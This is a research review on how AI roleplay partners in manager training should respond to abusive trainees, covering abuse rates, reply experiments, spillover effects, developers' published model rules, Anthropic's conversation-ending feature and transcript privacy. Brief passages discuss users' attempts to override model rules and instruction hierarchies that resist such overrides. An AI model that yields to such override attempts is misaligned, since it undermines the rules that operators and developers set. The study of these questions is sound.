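In the negotiation trial by Duddu and colleagues, fear fell by 0.19 points on a five-point scale with the AI coach and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT, a small and statistically borderline difference. The handbook raised people's sense of empowerment by 0.26 points, while neither AI tool raised it by more than 0.04. In interviews, people valued the chance to rehearse but found the AI's advice wordy and fragmented. The researchers did not have anyone negotiate afterwards, so the trial does not show whether people who felt less afraid bargained any better.

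*PieArena* (2026) is unusual because the researchers randomized the partner. In the last lecture of a negotiation course, students bargained with either a basic or a stronger AI buyer, and 92% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. The deal rate does not show which buyer the students learned more from. *Not My Truce* (2026) examines whether people with different personalities benefit differently from AI negotiation coaching. Confident and anxious managers might also differ in what they learn from a walkout.

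Research on AI practice for managers provides less evidence about learning. Wilhelm and colleagues interviewed managers about their opinions of a tool, which is useful for design but does not measure skill. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a voice system that managers already use to rehearse difficult conversations. Its developers acknowledge they have not shown that practicing with it improves real conversations. The system analyzes only the words a manager uses, so it would miss contempt in the tone of voice.

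### The missing trial of reactions to abuse

None of these trials randomized how a partner responds to an abusive trainee. Such a trial would be hard to run because most trainees may never insult the character. If one manager in 20 did, only 50 out of 1,000 would see the reaction being studied. If half of those met a forgiving employee and half met one who objected, each group would have 25 people. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which exceeds the effect of feedback on empathy in the CARE trial.

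The researchers could enlarge the groups by also counting milder conduct, such as contemptuous interruptions. They could also randomize the software's reaction to the first insult, as in the classroom follow-up. The managers in the two groups would then differ only by chance. Later insults would need a separate analysis, because the first reaction might already have encouraged or discouraged them.

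The main test should come some weeks after the practice, with an actor playing a different employee and raters who don't know how the first employee reacted. An AI employee would be a poor choice, since managers might have learned only what works with the software. The actor would need the right to stop the scene.

The trial should also randomize whether managers receive coaching, because the CARE results suggest that a coach may compensate for an unresponsive character. Researchers could then calculate the cost of forgiveness twice, once with a coach and once without:

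cost of forgiveness = later skill after an objection − later skill after forgiveness

If forgiving an insult greatly reduces learning without a coach but has almost no effect with one, designers could let the simulated employee forgive a fragile trainee as long as a coach explains how the insult would have affected a real person. If it greatly reduces learning in both cases, the employee should object even when a coach is present.

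## Studies of people who abuse conversational agents

The required size of that trial depends on how many trainees would insult the character in the first place. Researchers have counted abuse of chatbots, voice assistants and classroom software since the 2000s, and have tested which replies discourage it. Most of the people they studied were chatting anonymously and not as part of any training. A manager who practices under their own name may behave better, so the experiments on replies are more useful here than the counts.

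### How often people do it

In *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom* (Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering, 2008), 59 pupils aged 14 and 15 could chat with Joan, an animated woman whom the software introduced as an expert geographer, for help in choosing a site for a hospital in San Francisco. Of the 745 exchanges over two days, only 38 concerned the assignment. In 116 exchanges (16%), the pupil wrote something unacceptable at school, such as obscenities or flirtation, and 52 of these remarks were sexually explicit. About four in ten of the pupils who used Joan each day made sexually explicit remarks (11 of 25 on the first day and 10 of 26 on the second).

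The software was poor. When one pupil asked how to get an overlay map, it answered, "Try telling them your feelings." But pupils seldom insulted Joan for useless answers, and usually just stopped asking. One exchange turned nasty when Joan corrected a pupil's grammar. Veletsianos and colleagues suggest that pupils saw Joan as a subordinate and used insults to reassert her lower status. Their interpretation of the transcripts, if correct, matters for designing a simulated employee who objects to abuse, because some managers may take the objection as defiance.

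Estimates of how often people abuse commercial systems vary widely. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5%. They cite earlier estimates of 11% and 30%. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, found offensive language in more than 10% of conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Much of this abuse is sexual. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, collected examples of abuse from real use of three systems and found more sexual aggression than in other commonly used collections of abusive language.

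The largest recent count is lower, partly because it uses a stricter definition and a different unit. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, audited 777,453 English conversations from 2023 on a site where people compare language models. A list of hostile phrases and a commercial filter for harmful content between them flagged 4.96% of users' messages. Many of these were false alarms, or requests for offensive material that did not attack the assistant. After correcting a narrower set of flags for such errors, the team estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant, including attempts to force it to break its rules as well as insults. One insult, as the team paraphrased it, was "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake", which is close to what the manager says to the employee with the late reports.

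A rate of 0.90% sounds negligible, but a training scene contains many messages. If a trainee sends 20, and each has the same independent chance of being abusive, the chance of at least one abusive message is

1 − (1 − 0.009)²⁰ ≈ 0.17

or about one trainee in six. The real share would be lower, because abusive messages tend to come from the same conversations. The 0.90% could also be too low. A human reader who checked just 29 messages that neither method had flagged found four that should have counted.

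Zeng and colleagues also found a pattern that may help distinguish boundary testing from frustration. Attempts to override the model's rules, counted together with aggressive demands and false claims of authority, were most common in the user's first message (1.14%) and half as common in the second. Insults, threats and profanity became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations with at least twelve user messages. An insult that opens a scene is therefore more likely to be a test than one that comes after ten minutes of excuses. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are raw flags and most of the flagged insults and profanity were false alarms.

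The share of conversations with harassment differed thirteenfold between models, from 0.54% to 7.21%. Most of this difference was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, because some models attracted more hostile people. A training program that finds more abuse of one character than another should likewise not conclude that the character provoked it, unless the program assigned trainees to characters at random.

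### Whether a reply seems appropriate

Experiments on how an agent should answer abuse have used three measures of success: whether the reply seems appropriate, whether the abuse stops, and whether the person behaves better later. A reply can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Cercas Curry and Rieser sent sexually harassing messages to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, older rule-based chatbots and several other systems, and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 crowd workers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", scored highest (0.480) and ranked first in every age group. Not answering scored 0.445, and telling the user off scored 0.423. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) scored lowest.

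The differences near the top of the ranking are small, with about a third of a standard deviation between refusing politely and telling the user off. The order also changed with context, as raters ranked telling the user off third after a sexualized insult but eighth after a question about the system's gender or sexuality. Raters aged 45 and over scored jokes at 0.308, while younger groups scored them between 0.43 and 0.45, though the age comparison rests on only 190 raters.

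Silence came second overall, so a reply that hides the harm from the manager can still seem appropriate to an observer.

In a 2020 study by Chin, Molefi and Yi, each participant directed one kind of verbal abuse at three agents in turn. One agent avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants reported their guilt, shame and anger, on the theory that guilt and shame restrain aggression. They felt less anger and more guilt with the empathetic agent, and judged it the most capable. They rated the avoiding agent the most inappropriate and the least competent.

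The experiment's weakness is that the researchers asked participants to be abusive. Cercas Curry and Rieser raised this objection to an earlier study by Chin and Yi. People following instructions may feel less guilty than people who meant what they said, or may report guilt because they were asked about it. Even sincere guilt may not lead people to behave differently.

### Whether the abuse stops

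Li and colleagues studied real users who abused their Alexa chatbot. Over three months in 2020, the chatbot recorded 13,276 conversations in which a user said something offensive. The software picked one kind of reply to use throughout each conversation, and the researchers counted how often the user offended again.

| Reply to the offensive remark | Example | Users who offended again |
|---|---|---|
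| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Avoid the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Object, then change the subject | The remark is too suggestive to discuss; who is your favorite musician? | 47% |
| Avoid, then change the subject | As above, without the objection | 47% |
| Empathize, then change the subject | Sorry to disappoint you; who is your favorite musician? | 43% |
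| Avoid, use the user's name, then change the subject | As above, addressed to "Peter" | 41% |

Changing the subject cut repeat offenses by half, and the rest of the reply made little difference. The advantage of addressing users by name is hard to interpret, because the software could do this only with users who had volunteered their names, and they may have been friendlier to begin with.

Users did not offend again more often when the chatbot objected to the remark, as long as it then offered a new topic. This is encouraging for designers who want the simulated employee to object. The reply "Please don't call me useless. Can I explain what held up the reports?" also objects and then offers a new topic, which gives the manager something to do other than argue.

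The result for "Why did you say that?" may not apply to a coach who pauses the scene to ask what the manager was trying to achieve. Li and colleagues never paired the question with a change of subject, which may explain most of its failure. Their software also counted any offensive phrase, so it would have recorded a user who answered honestly by quoting the remark as offending again. A coach also has the advantage of not being the target of the remark. Still, the result is a good reason to move quickly from the question to another attempt at the conversation.

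An agent can stop a user's abuse without teaching the user why it was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that if an agent avoids the subject without pointing out the offense, users may come to believe that such remarks go unnoticed in real life too. By their measure, a simulated employee who responds to "you're useless, stop talking" by cheerfully asking about next week's schedule could still count as a success.

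Apologizing may be worse than changing the subject. In the conversations that Zeng and colleagues audited, the phrase list flagged hostility in 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology from the assistant and 1.66% of the others. The association was weaker but still present after the team accounted for earlier hostility. More than half of the genuine apologies they checked deflected the problem without fixing it. The study did not assign apologies at random, and a difficult request could produce both an apology and an angry user. But the result raises the possibility that an employee who apologizes when insulted will receive more insults.

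### How current models answer repeated abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of the language models behind today's practice partners. In each conversation, run in July 2026, the user began with a harmless request, such as help with code or writing, and escalated through frustration and insults to sustained abuse by the fifth message. Three other models classified the replies, and human coders checked a sample.

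By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in 24 of 48 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Four models never did. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did so, it typically wrote "Understood. I will leave the conversation here," and it never objected to the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 objected to the tone in 47 cases and offered further help in all 48, but worked on the task in only seven. Grok 4.5 did some work on the task in 44.

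None of the models left during the first three messages, even though the third contained an insult. A single outburst from a manager therefore seems unlikely to end a scene. But Guey and colleagues gave the models no character to play, and a role may change how they react. Some of the models' habits could still carry over into a portrayal. An employee who says "I can help when you are ready" sounds like an assistant, and one who leaves without mentioning the insult gives the manager a consequence without explaining it. The study measured only the models' words, so it can't show which of these responses would improve a user's behavior.

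### Whether the person behaves better later

The best evidence on later behavior comes from people who had been abusive to other people. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. They invited users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to talk with a chatbot about their online behavior. The 893 who agreed were randomly assigned to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

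The first chatbots asked users why they had written the removed comment. Of the users who replied, 12% reflected on their behavior and 29% were hostile. A second set of chatbots was more casual and opened with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Of the users who replied to these, 34% reflected and 11% were hostile. The new approach may have helped, but the two groups of users may also have differed, because the second invitation was less confrontational and a smaller share of recipients accepted it.

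Some users thanked the chatbot and promised to do better. Over the following month, though, people assigned to a chatbot were no less toxic than the control group on any measure. Users who had reflected did not improve more than those who had not. Those who had been most toxic beforehand were the most likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

Half of the conversations had three or fewer messages from each side, and some people in the chatbot groups never replied, so a course with repeated practice and a human instructor might do more. But the experiment is a reason not to treat a trainee's remorse as proof of learning. A manager who tells the coach "you're right, that was out of line" may mean it and still make the same remark to an employee later.

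### Whether the treatment of machines carries over to people

If insulting a simulated employee makes a manager harsher with real ones, the case for responding to the insult is much stronger. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of carry-over *norm leakage* in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They propose that people who give curt orders to an always obliging machine get used to being curt and then talk to other people the same way.

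Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) ran the experiment closest to the manager's situation, reported in *How Human Is AI?*. They recruited Americans who supervise others at work and had them complete two tasks with ChatGPT. They told some to praise its answers, some to blame it and say it should be ashamed, some to express anger and some to stay neutral. Each supervisor then wrote an email to Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had admitted to forgetting an important product test. Raters who did not know the instructions scored 151 emails for hostility from 1 to 5. The average was 2.08 among supervisors who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.21 among those who had praised it.

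The reported difference is between supervisors who blamed ChatGPT and supervisors who praised it, so it may not show contempt spreading from a machine to an employee. Praise may have softened the emails as much as blame made them harsher. The supervisors were also following instructions and wrote to Jamie soon afterwards, so a lingering mood could explain the result as well as a new habit could.

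Two other groups of studies found that contact with software can affect how people treat each other, even without abuse. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with a total of 1,261 people. Participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated another person's work more harshly than those who thought they had worked with a human. According to Gu and colleagues, all participants had worked with the same model, and the effect was 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59% of the other group.

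In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play economic games, first with a bot or a person and then with other people. Playing with bots reduced empathic concern, and players who had met an uncooperative bot cooperated less with people afterwards. The second result suggests that a simulated employee's behavior might affect how a manager treats the next person, though declining to share money in a game is very different from insulting someone.

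Gu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Someone who has just insulted an employee needs that willingness, and a character who forgives everything could weaken it.

People who abuse conversational agents may not treat humans the same way, because people behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that insulting an assistant is a problem only if it hurts somebody or leads the user to treat real people the same way, and that the evidence for such carry-over is unclear. Veletsianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants put in more effort, and said more about the relationship, when they believed their partner was human. They also cite a survey that found about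 14% of children had harassed other users in online chat, far below the share of pupils who made sexual remarks to Joan.

However, people who know the difference may still be affected. In the experiments by Tey and colleagues, participants judged others more harshly because they believed their earlier partner was an AI. The comparison between Joan and the survey also involves different children and different kinds of misconduct. If nobody has followed people who abuse machines for long enough to see whether they change, the lack of evidence for lasting harm is only weak evidence that there is none. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for their view is short-term, and that some people may instead practice patience with AI.

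The experiments make it fairly likely that abusing a machine has a small, temporary effect on how people treat each other, but they do not show that it creates a lasting habit of abusing people.

### When the exercise exists to build habits

A training program depends on behavior practiced with a simulator carrying over to interactions with people, so it can't simply assume that tact will carry over but contempt won't. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can remain undecided about whether such carry-over happens.

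Practiced skills and insults might still carry over to work unequally. A manager who practices interrupting politely intends to do it at work, and the coach encourages it. The same manager may regard an insult typed out of curiosity as a joke with no bearing on real employees. Discussing the insult openly in a debriefing can strengthen that distinction. Without a debriefing, the manager has rehearsed an insult that could be said to a real employee, in a scene designed to resemble a real meeting, and has seen how the simulated employee reacted.

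That resemblance also limits which remedies suit a simulator. Gu and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants could use clearly nonhuman voices or styles, so that users keep the two kinds of conversation separate. In a simulator, this might stop a manager's bad habits from carrying over to real employees, but it could also stop good habits from carrying over. Their other advice fits training better. They want systems to answer demeaning messages with calm assertiveness instead of silent compliance, which an outspoken employee can do in character, and to say openly when a request is uncivil, which a coach can do.

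A training program also needs a different measure of success from a voice assistant company, which may be satisfied when the user stops swearing. In a simulator, a manager who insults the employee once, notices the reaction and repairs the damage may have learned more than one who stayed polite because nothing went wrong. Counting insults per session could therefore rank the two managers in the wrong order.

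The email to Jamie is a cheap alternative that a trial comparing forgiving and objecting employees could use alongside a later scene with an actor. Each manager would email a different subordinate who has admitted a mistake, once after the session and again a few weeks later, and raters would score both emails for hostility.

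## What current AI systems are instructed to do

Developers have had to choose how their characters react without waiting for such a trial. Several have published their instructions, which are good evidence of what they intended. But a model may not follow its instructions, and even if it does, the trainee may learn nothing. Whether a model follows its rules therefore has to be tested. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's rules for its own models as a "north star" and presents tests of how well the models follow them.

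### Primer's practice agent

The instructions for the practice agent in Primer, the Wharton School's open-source simulation builder, include "Never break character." Mollick and colleagues want students to learn from consequences in the story, so the agent should respond to a student's errors with whatever frustration, confusion or curiosity the character would naturally show. The agent may still cut a meeting short if the student does badly, and one suggested ending is an abrupt dismissal.

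In Primer's other kind of exercise, the student explains something to a peer or employee who needs help. If the student becomes impatient, the agent should again react as the character would, which for a naive character can mean "misguided acceptance". If the student is condescending, the agent should become frustrated, disengaged or defensive. Under these instructions, the employee with the late reports could snap back, withdraw, or meekly agree that they are useless, depending on the personality the educator chose.

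An employee's meek agreement teaches the manager little unless someone explains it afterwards. In Primer, a separate feedback agent does this, so the agent playing the employee doesn't have to coach the student during the meeting. When the scene ends, the practice agent saves a verbatim transcript and moves the student on to the feedback agent, which asks for the student's own view and then discusses one or two strengths and one or two weaknesses, citing particular moments.

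The feedback agent could still overlook an insult, because the educator's design gives it two or three criteria, and these might all concern the clarity of the criticism rather than courtesy. The template's sample farewell also praises the student for "some really solid work", which would be inappropriate if the student had just abused an employee.

The practice agent's difficulty adjustment is a bigger risk. Before each reply, the agent has to consider whether the student is struggling and whether to make the scene easier. A model could treat "you're useless, stop talking" as a sign of struggle and make the employee more cooperative, which would reward the insult. Mollick and colleagues do not report this happening, but an educator could guard against it by specifying in the design that rudeness never makes the employee more cooperative.

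The prompts printed in the paper contain no rule about abuse or distressed students. They mention further instructions on error handling and security that the paper does not reproduce, so the software may include such a rule. Adding one would take little work because the practice agent can already end the scene and hand the student over.

Mollick and colleagues call Primer a research prototype and warn against using it in classrooms without appropriate guardrails and further testing. They have not reviewed it against American student-privacy laws, and they say they know too little about whether its characters rely on stereotypes. They also suggest that a later version could carry a story across several weeks, which would show consequences that a single session cannot. For example, an employee whom the manager insulted in the first week could be guarded in the second.

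### Teachers' instructions to ChatGPT

Some teachers use an ordinary chatbot with a much simpler setup. OpenAI's education newsletter of August 2026 describes how Doyle Srader, who teaches conflict resolution at Bushnell University, has students argue with ChatGPT's voice mode. Srader uploads disputes from a newspaper column. In one, Edward wants his wife Alice's siblings to stop using his toothbrush, and the student plays Edward while ChatGPT plays Alice. Srader can make ChatGPT's character defensive or verbally aggressive, and students can pause or restart whenever they like.

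The newsletter recommends that teachers who want to copy the exercise give the character a motivation, two points it will not concede, and "a rule not to settle too quickly". Students run the scene twice and change one tactic the second time.

The rule counters models' tendency to soften characters without being asked, but it controls only how fast the character agrees. The employee could follow it by holding out over the new deadline while never minding the insult. It also delays agreement whether the manager is courteous or abusive. In training about abuse, the designer would have to tie the delay to the manager's conduct. For example, the employee might agree after two good questions from a courteous manager, but also expect an apology from one who had been insulting.

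Carlos Castañeda, who trains counselors at St. Edward's University and Palo Alto University, instructs ChatGPT to stay in character as a client until the student says "simulation over", and then to give feedback. He also excludes crisis-level scenarios unless an instructor assigns one, and has ChatGPT direct real concerns to a professor, therapist or other professional. Unlike the printed Primer prompts, his instructions therefore cover what happens if a student becomes distressed.

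An exit phrase, like a time-out that the trainee has to call, works only if the trainee uses it. The newsletter is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no measured results for either course.

### What an operator can set

An *operator* is a business or school that builds a product on another company's model. The operator writes the role instructions, so it decides who the simulated employee is, how angry the employee can get, what ends the scene and whether a coach can interrupt. The company that made the model limits those choices.

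OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and instructions with more authority override those with less. Neither operators nor users can override rules at the "platform" level. Operators rank above users, so if an operator tells the model to play an employee who objects to insults, a manager using the simulator should not be able to cancel that instruction by typing "stop arguing and agree with me."

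Srader's students talk to ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI makes further commitments for its own consumer products. Under its October 2025 *Model Spec*, customization of these products should never override any principle ranked above a "guideline", a default that users can change. A teacher can therefore make Alice aggressive, but the model should still follow its firmer rules.

Anthropic uses an equivalent document in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. Under one of its rules, which thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a persona.

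An operator therefore cannot rely on Claude to stay in character in every case. If the manager stops and seriously asks whether a person is typing the employee's lines, Claude should acknowledge that it is an AI. This applies only when the manager asks "sincerely". If the manager snaps "what are you, a robot?" as an insult to the employee, Claude can answer in role. A model might mistake one kind of question for the other. A clear prebriefing avoids most of this difficulty, because a manager who already knows that the employee is software seldom needs to ask.

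None of these rules obliges the employee to forgive an insult or to object to one, so the operator has to make that choice.

### Models that can end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations. Claude may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). It should not end the conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message.

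This would seldom affect the scene about late reports. A single insult falls far short of the conditions, and a company training managers would probably use separate software, not the consumer chat products where Anthropic introduced the feature. A manager who did trigger it in Anthropic's app would see a closed chat instead of an employee walking out. The manager could then edit an earlier message, much like replaying the scene from before the insult, but would have no coach and no hurt employee to apologize to.

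Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment that it would keep refining. It is unclear whether Anthropic's newer models have the same ability under the same conditions. Guey and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 but recorded only what the model wrote, so their test does not answer this question.

### Whether the model itself needs protection

Anthropic built the feature mainly with possible AI welfare in mind, but said it is also relevant to alignment and safeguards. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic now entertains the idea that Claude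 might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

Someone who doubts that a language model feels anything can still accept the argument for an exit. Let p be the probability that abuse can harm the model, h the size of that harm, and c the cost of letting the model leave. The exit is worth having if

p × h > c

Anthropic describes the exit as a measure with little downside. That holds in consumer chat, because the user can begin again. In a simulator, the trainee also loses whatever they would have learned from the rest of the scene. If the employee's departure removes the manager's chance to apologize, the same p and h may no longer justify the exit.

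A character's distressed words do not seem to be evidence of distress in the model. The designer asked for a hurt employee, and the same model would write a cheerful one on request, so the employee's words reflect the instructions. A more convincing portrayal of pain is a sign of better writing and should not make anyone more worried about the software.

But the reply does not show that the model has no welfare. An actor's tears on stage are weak evidence of how the actor feels, yet some SPs in Paris developed real symptoms. Evidence about the model has to come from outside the role, for instance from whether it leaves when it is free to. Anthropic's tests come closer to providing such evidence, although training also shapes a model's preferences. The harmful requests that Anthropic mentions, such as help with acts of terror, are also very different from an insult in a management course.

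The target of the insult may also matter. "You're useless" is aimed at the employee, but a manager who says "you stupid program" is insulting the software and has already left the roleplay. That gives a coach a reason to step in, whether or not the model can suffer.

Concern for the model would therefore rarely change how a designer handles a single session, because a trainee who has ignored both the employee's reaction and a coach's warning has little left to learn from the scene. The concern matters more when abuse is frequent. For example, running an insult scene a hundred times to test the employee's reactions would expose the model to more abuse than most classes would. A developer who takes AI welfare seriously could start with a smaller test and stop once the results are clear.

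### Staying in character and stepping out

Designers have good reason to instruct a simulated employee never to break character. If the employee turns into a polite assistant at the first sharp word, the manager never finds out how the employee would have reacted, and a user who is testing boundaries gets the break they wanted. But the rule applies only to the character and doesn't have to apply to the rest of the program. The table compares a character who cannot leave, a character who can leave within the story, and a program in which a separate coach can also pause the scene.

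| What the manager says | No exit | Exit within the story | A coach can also pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're useless, stop talking" | The employee goes quiet and the meeting continues | The employee goes quiet or ends the meeting | The coach waits to see whether the manager notices |
| A third insult, after two visible reactions | The employee endures it | The employee walks out | The coach stops the scene and calls the remarks abuse |
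| "I can't do this, I feel sick" | The employee reacts as a worried subordinate | The employee suggests finishing tomorrow | The coach asks how the manager is and offers a human contact |
| "Seriously, is a real person typing this?" | The employee acts puzzled | The employee acts puzzled | The coach explains that the employee is software |

An exit within the story is mostly enough for the first two remarks, but not for the other two. A simulated employee can kindly postpone a meeting, but if the manager is really unwell, someone needs to address them as a trainee, outside the story. The standards for human role players let the actor stop a harmful scene, and a simulator without an actor needs another part of the program to do that.

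A coach that monitors every message will sometimes stop the scene by mistake. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and these errors are independent, a session of 20 harmless messages has about an 18% chance of at least one false stop. Waiting for a second flag lowers the chance to about 1.7%, which is another reason to wait after a single insult. For threats or signs of distress, a mistaken interruption does much less harm than a missed warning, so the coach should still step in at once.

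Trainees can also misuse exits within the story. In Primer, an abrupt dismissal leads straight to feedback, so a bored manager could learn that an insult is the quickest way to finish. The designer could prevent this by adding a second meeting with the same employee, where the manager has to try to repair the relationship.

### Who reads the transcript

Primer's practice agent keeps a journal of its plans and observations for educators and system administrators, and has instructions not to show it to the student. It also writes an assessment that includes the character's evaluation of the student. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *The Primer Project*, the educator receives individual and aggregate reports after a session. An abusive manager's file could therefore include a harsh evaluation by an employee character whom the designer had made easily hurt. The software should label that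 evaluation as the character's opinion, or a later reader may take it for a neutral assessment.

The company that supplies the model may also handle the text. Mollick and colleagues make schools responsible for a data-processing agreement with each provider, and note that privacy depends partly on whether the model runs locally or remotely. Neither they nor the teachers in the OpenAI newsletter describe an alert that flags abusive trainees, but an employer could easily add one to a program that stores transcripts.

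Srader's exercise shows how private practice can turn into assessment. The newsletter recommends it partly because students can try awkward wording without subjecting a classmate to the first attempt. Srader is also developing it into an assessment that uses the transcript or recording as evidence, and in which students don't know exactly how he has configured the character. Both uses are reasonable, but students need to know before a session whether it is practice or assessment. Castañeda's students submit the record themselves, and he reads it and assigns the grade, treating the software's score as advisory.

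Managers who expect human resources to read their flagged sessions will probably be polite to the simulated employee. The training could then appear to succeed while hiding contempt that a coach might have helped with. The prospect of review could also discourage fair criticism, as a vague rule against abuse could. But if sessions were completely secret, nobody would notice a trainee who threatens the simulated employee in every session or a badly written scene that provokes half the class.

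A training program could handle this by separating practice from assessment. Only the trainee and the coaching software would see transcripts of practice sessions, except in cases stated in the prebriefing. A credible threat to a real person, or a sign that the trainee may harm themselves, would go to a named member of staff, but an insult to a fictional employee would not. The assessed session would come later, and the trainee would know who would read its transcript.

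The course designer could still receive totals from the practice sessions. If 9 of 40 managers insult the employee at the same point, the scene may need rewriting, and the designer can learn this without seeing any names. In a group of four, though, a total may reveal who insulted the employee. Trainees should also be able to see and dispute a flagged line, particularly in a voice system, where a transcription error could record an insult that nobody spoke.

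An instructor should promise only as much privacy as the software provides. In Primer, it would be false to say "Nobody will see this." The instructor could instead say "I will read the transcript, but your employer won't," provided that the employer has no access to the records.
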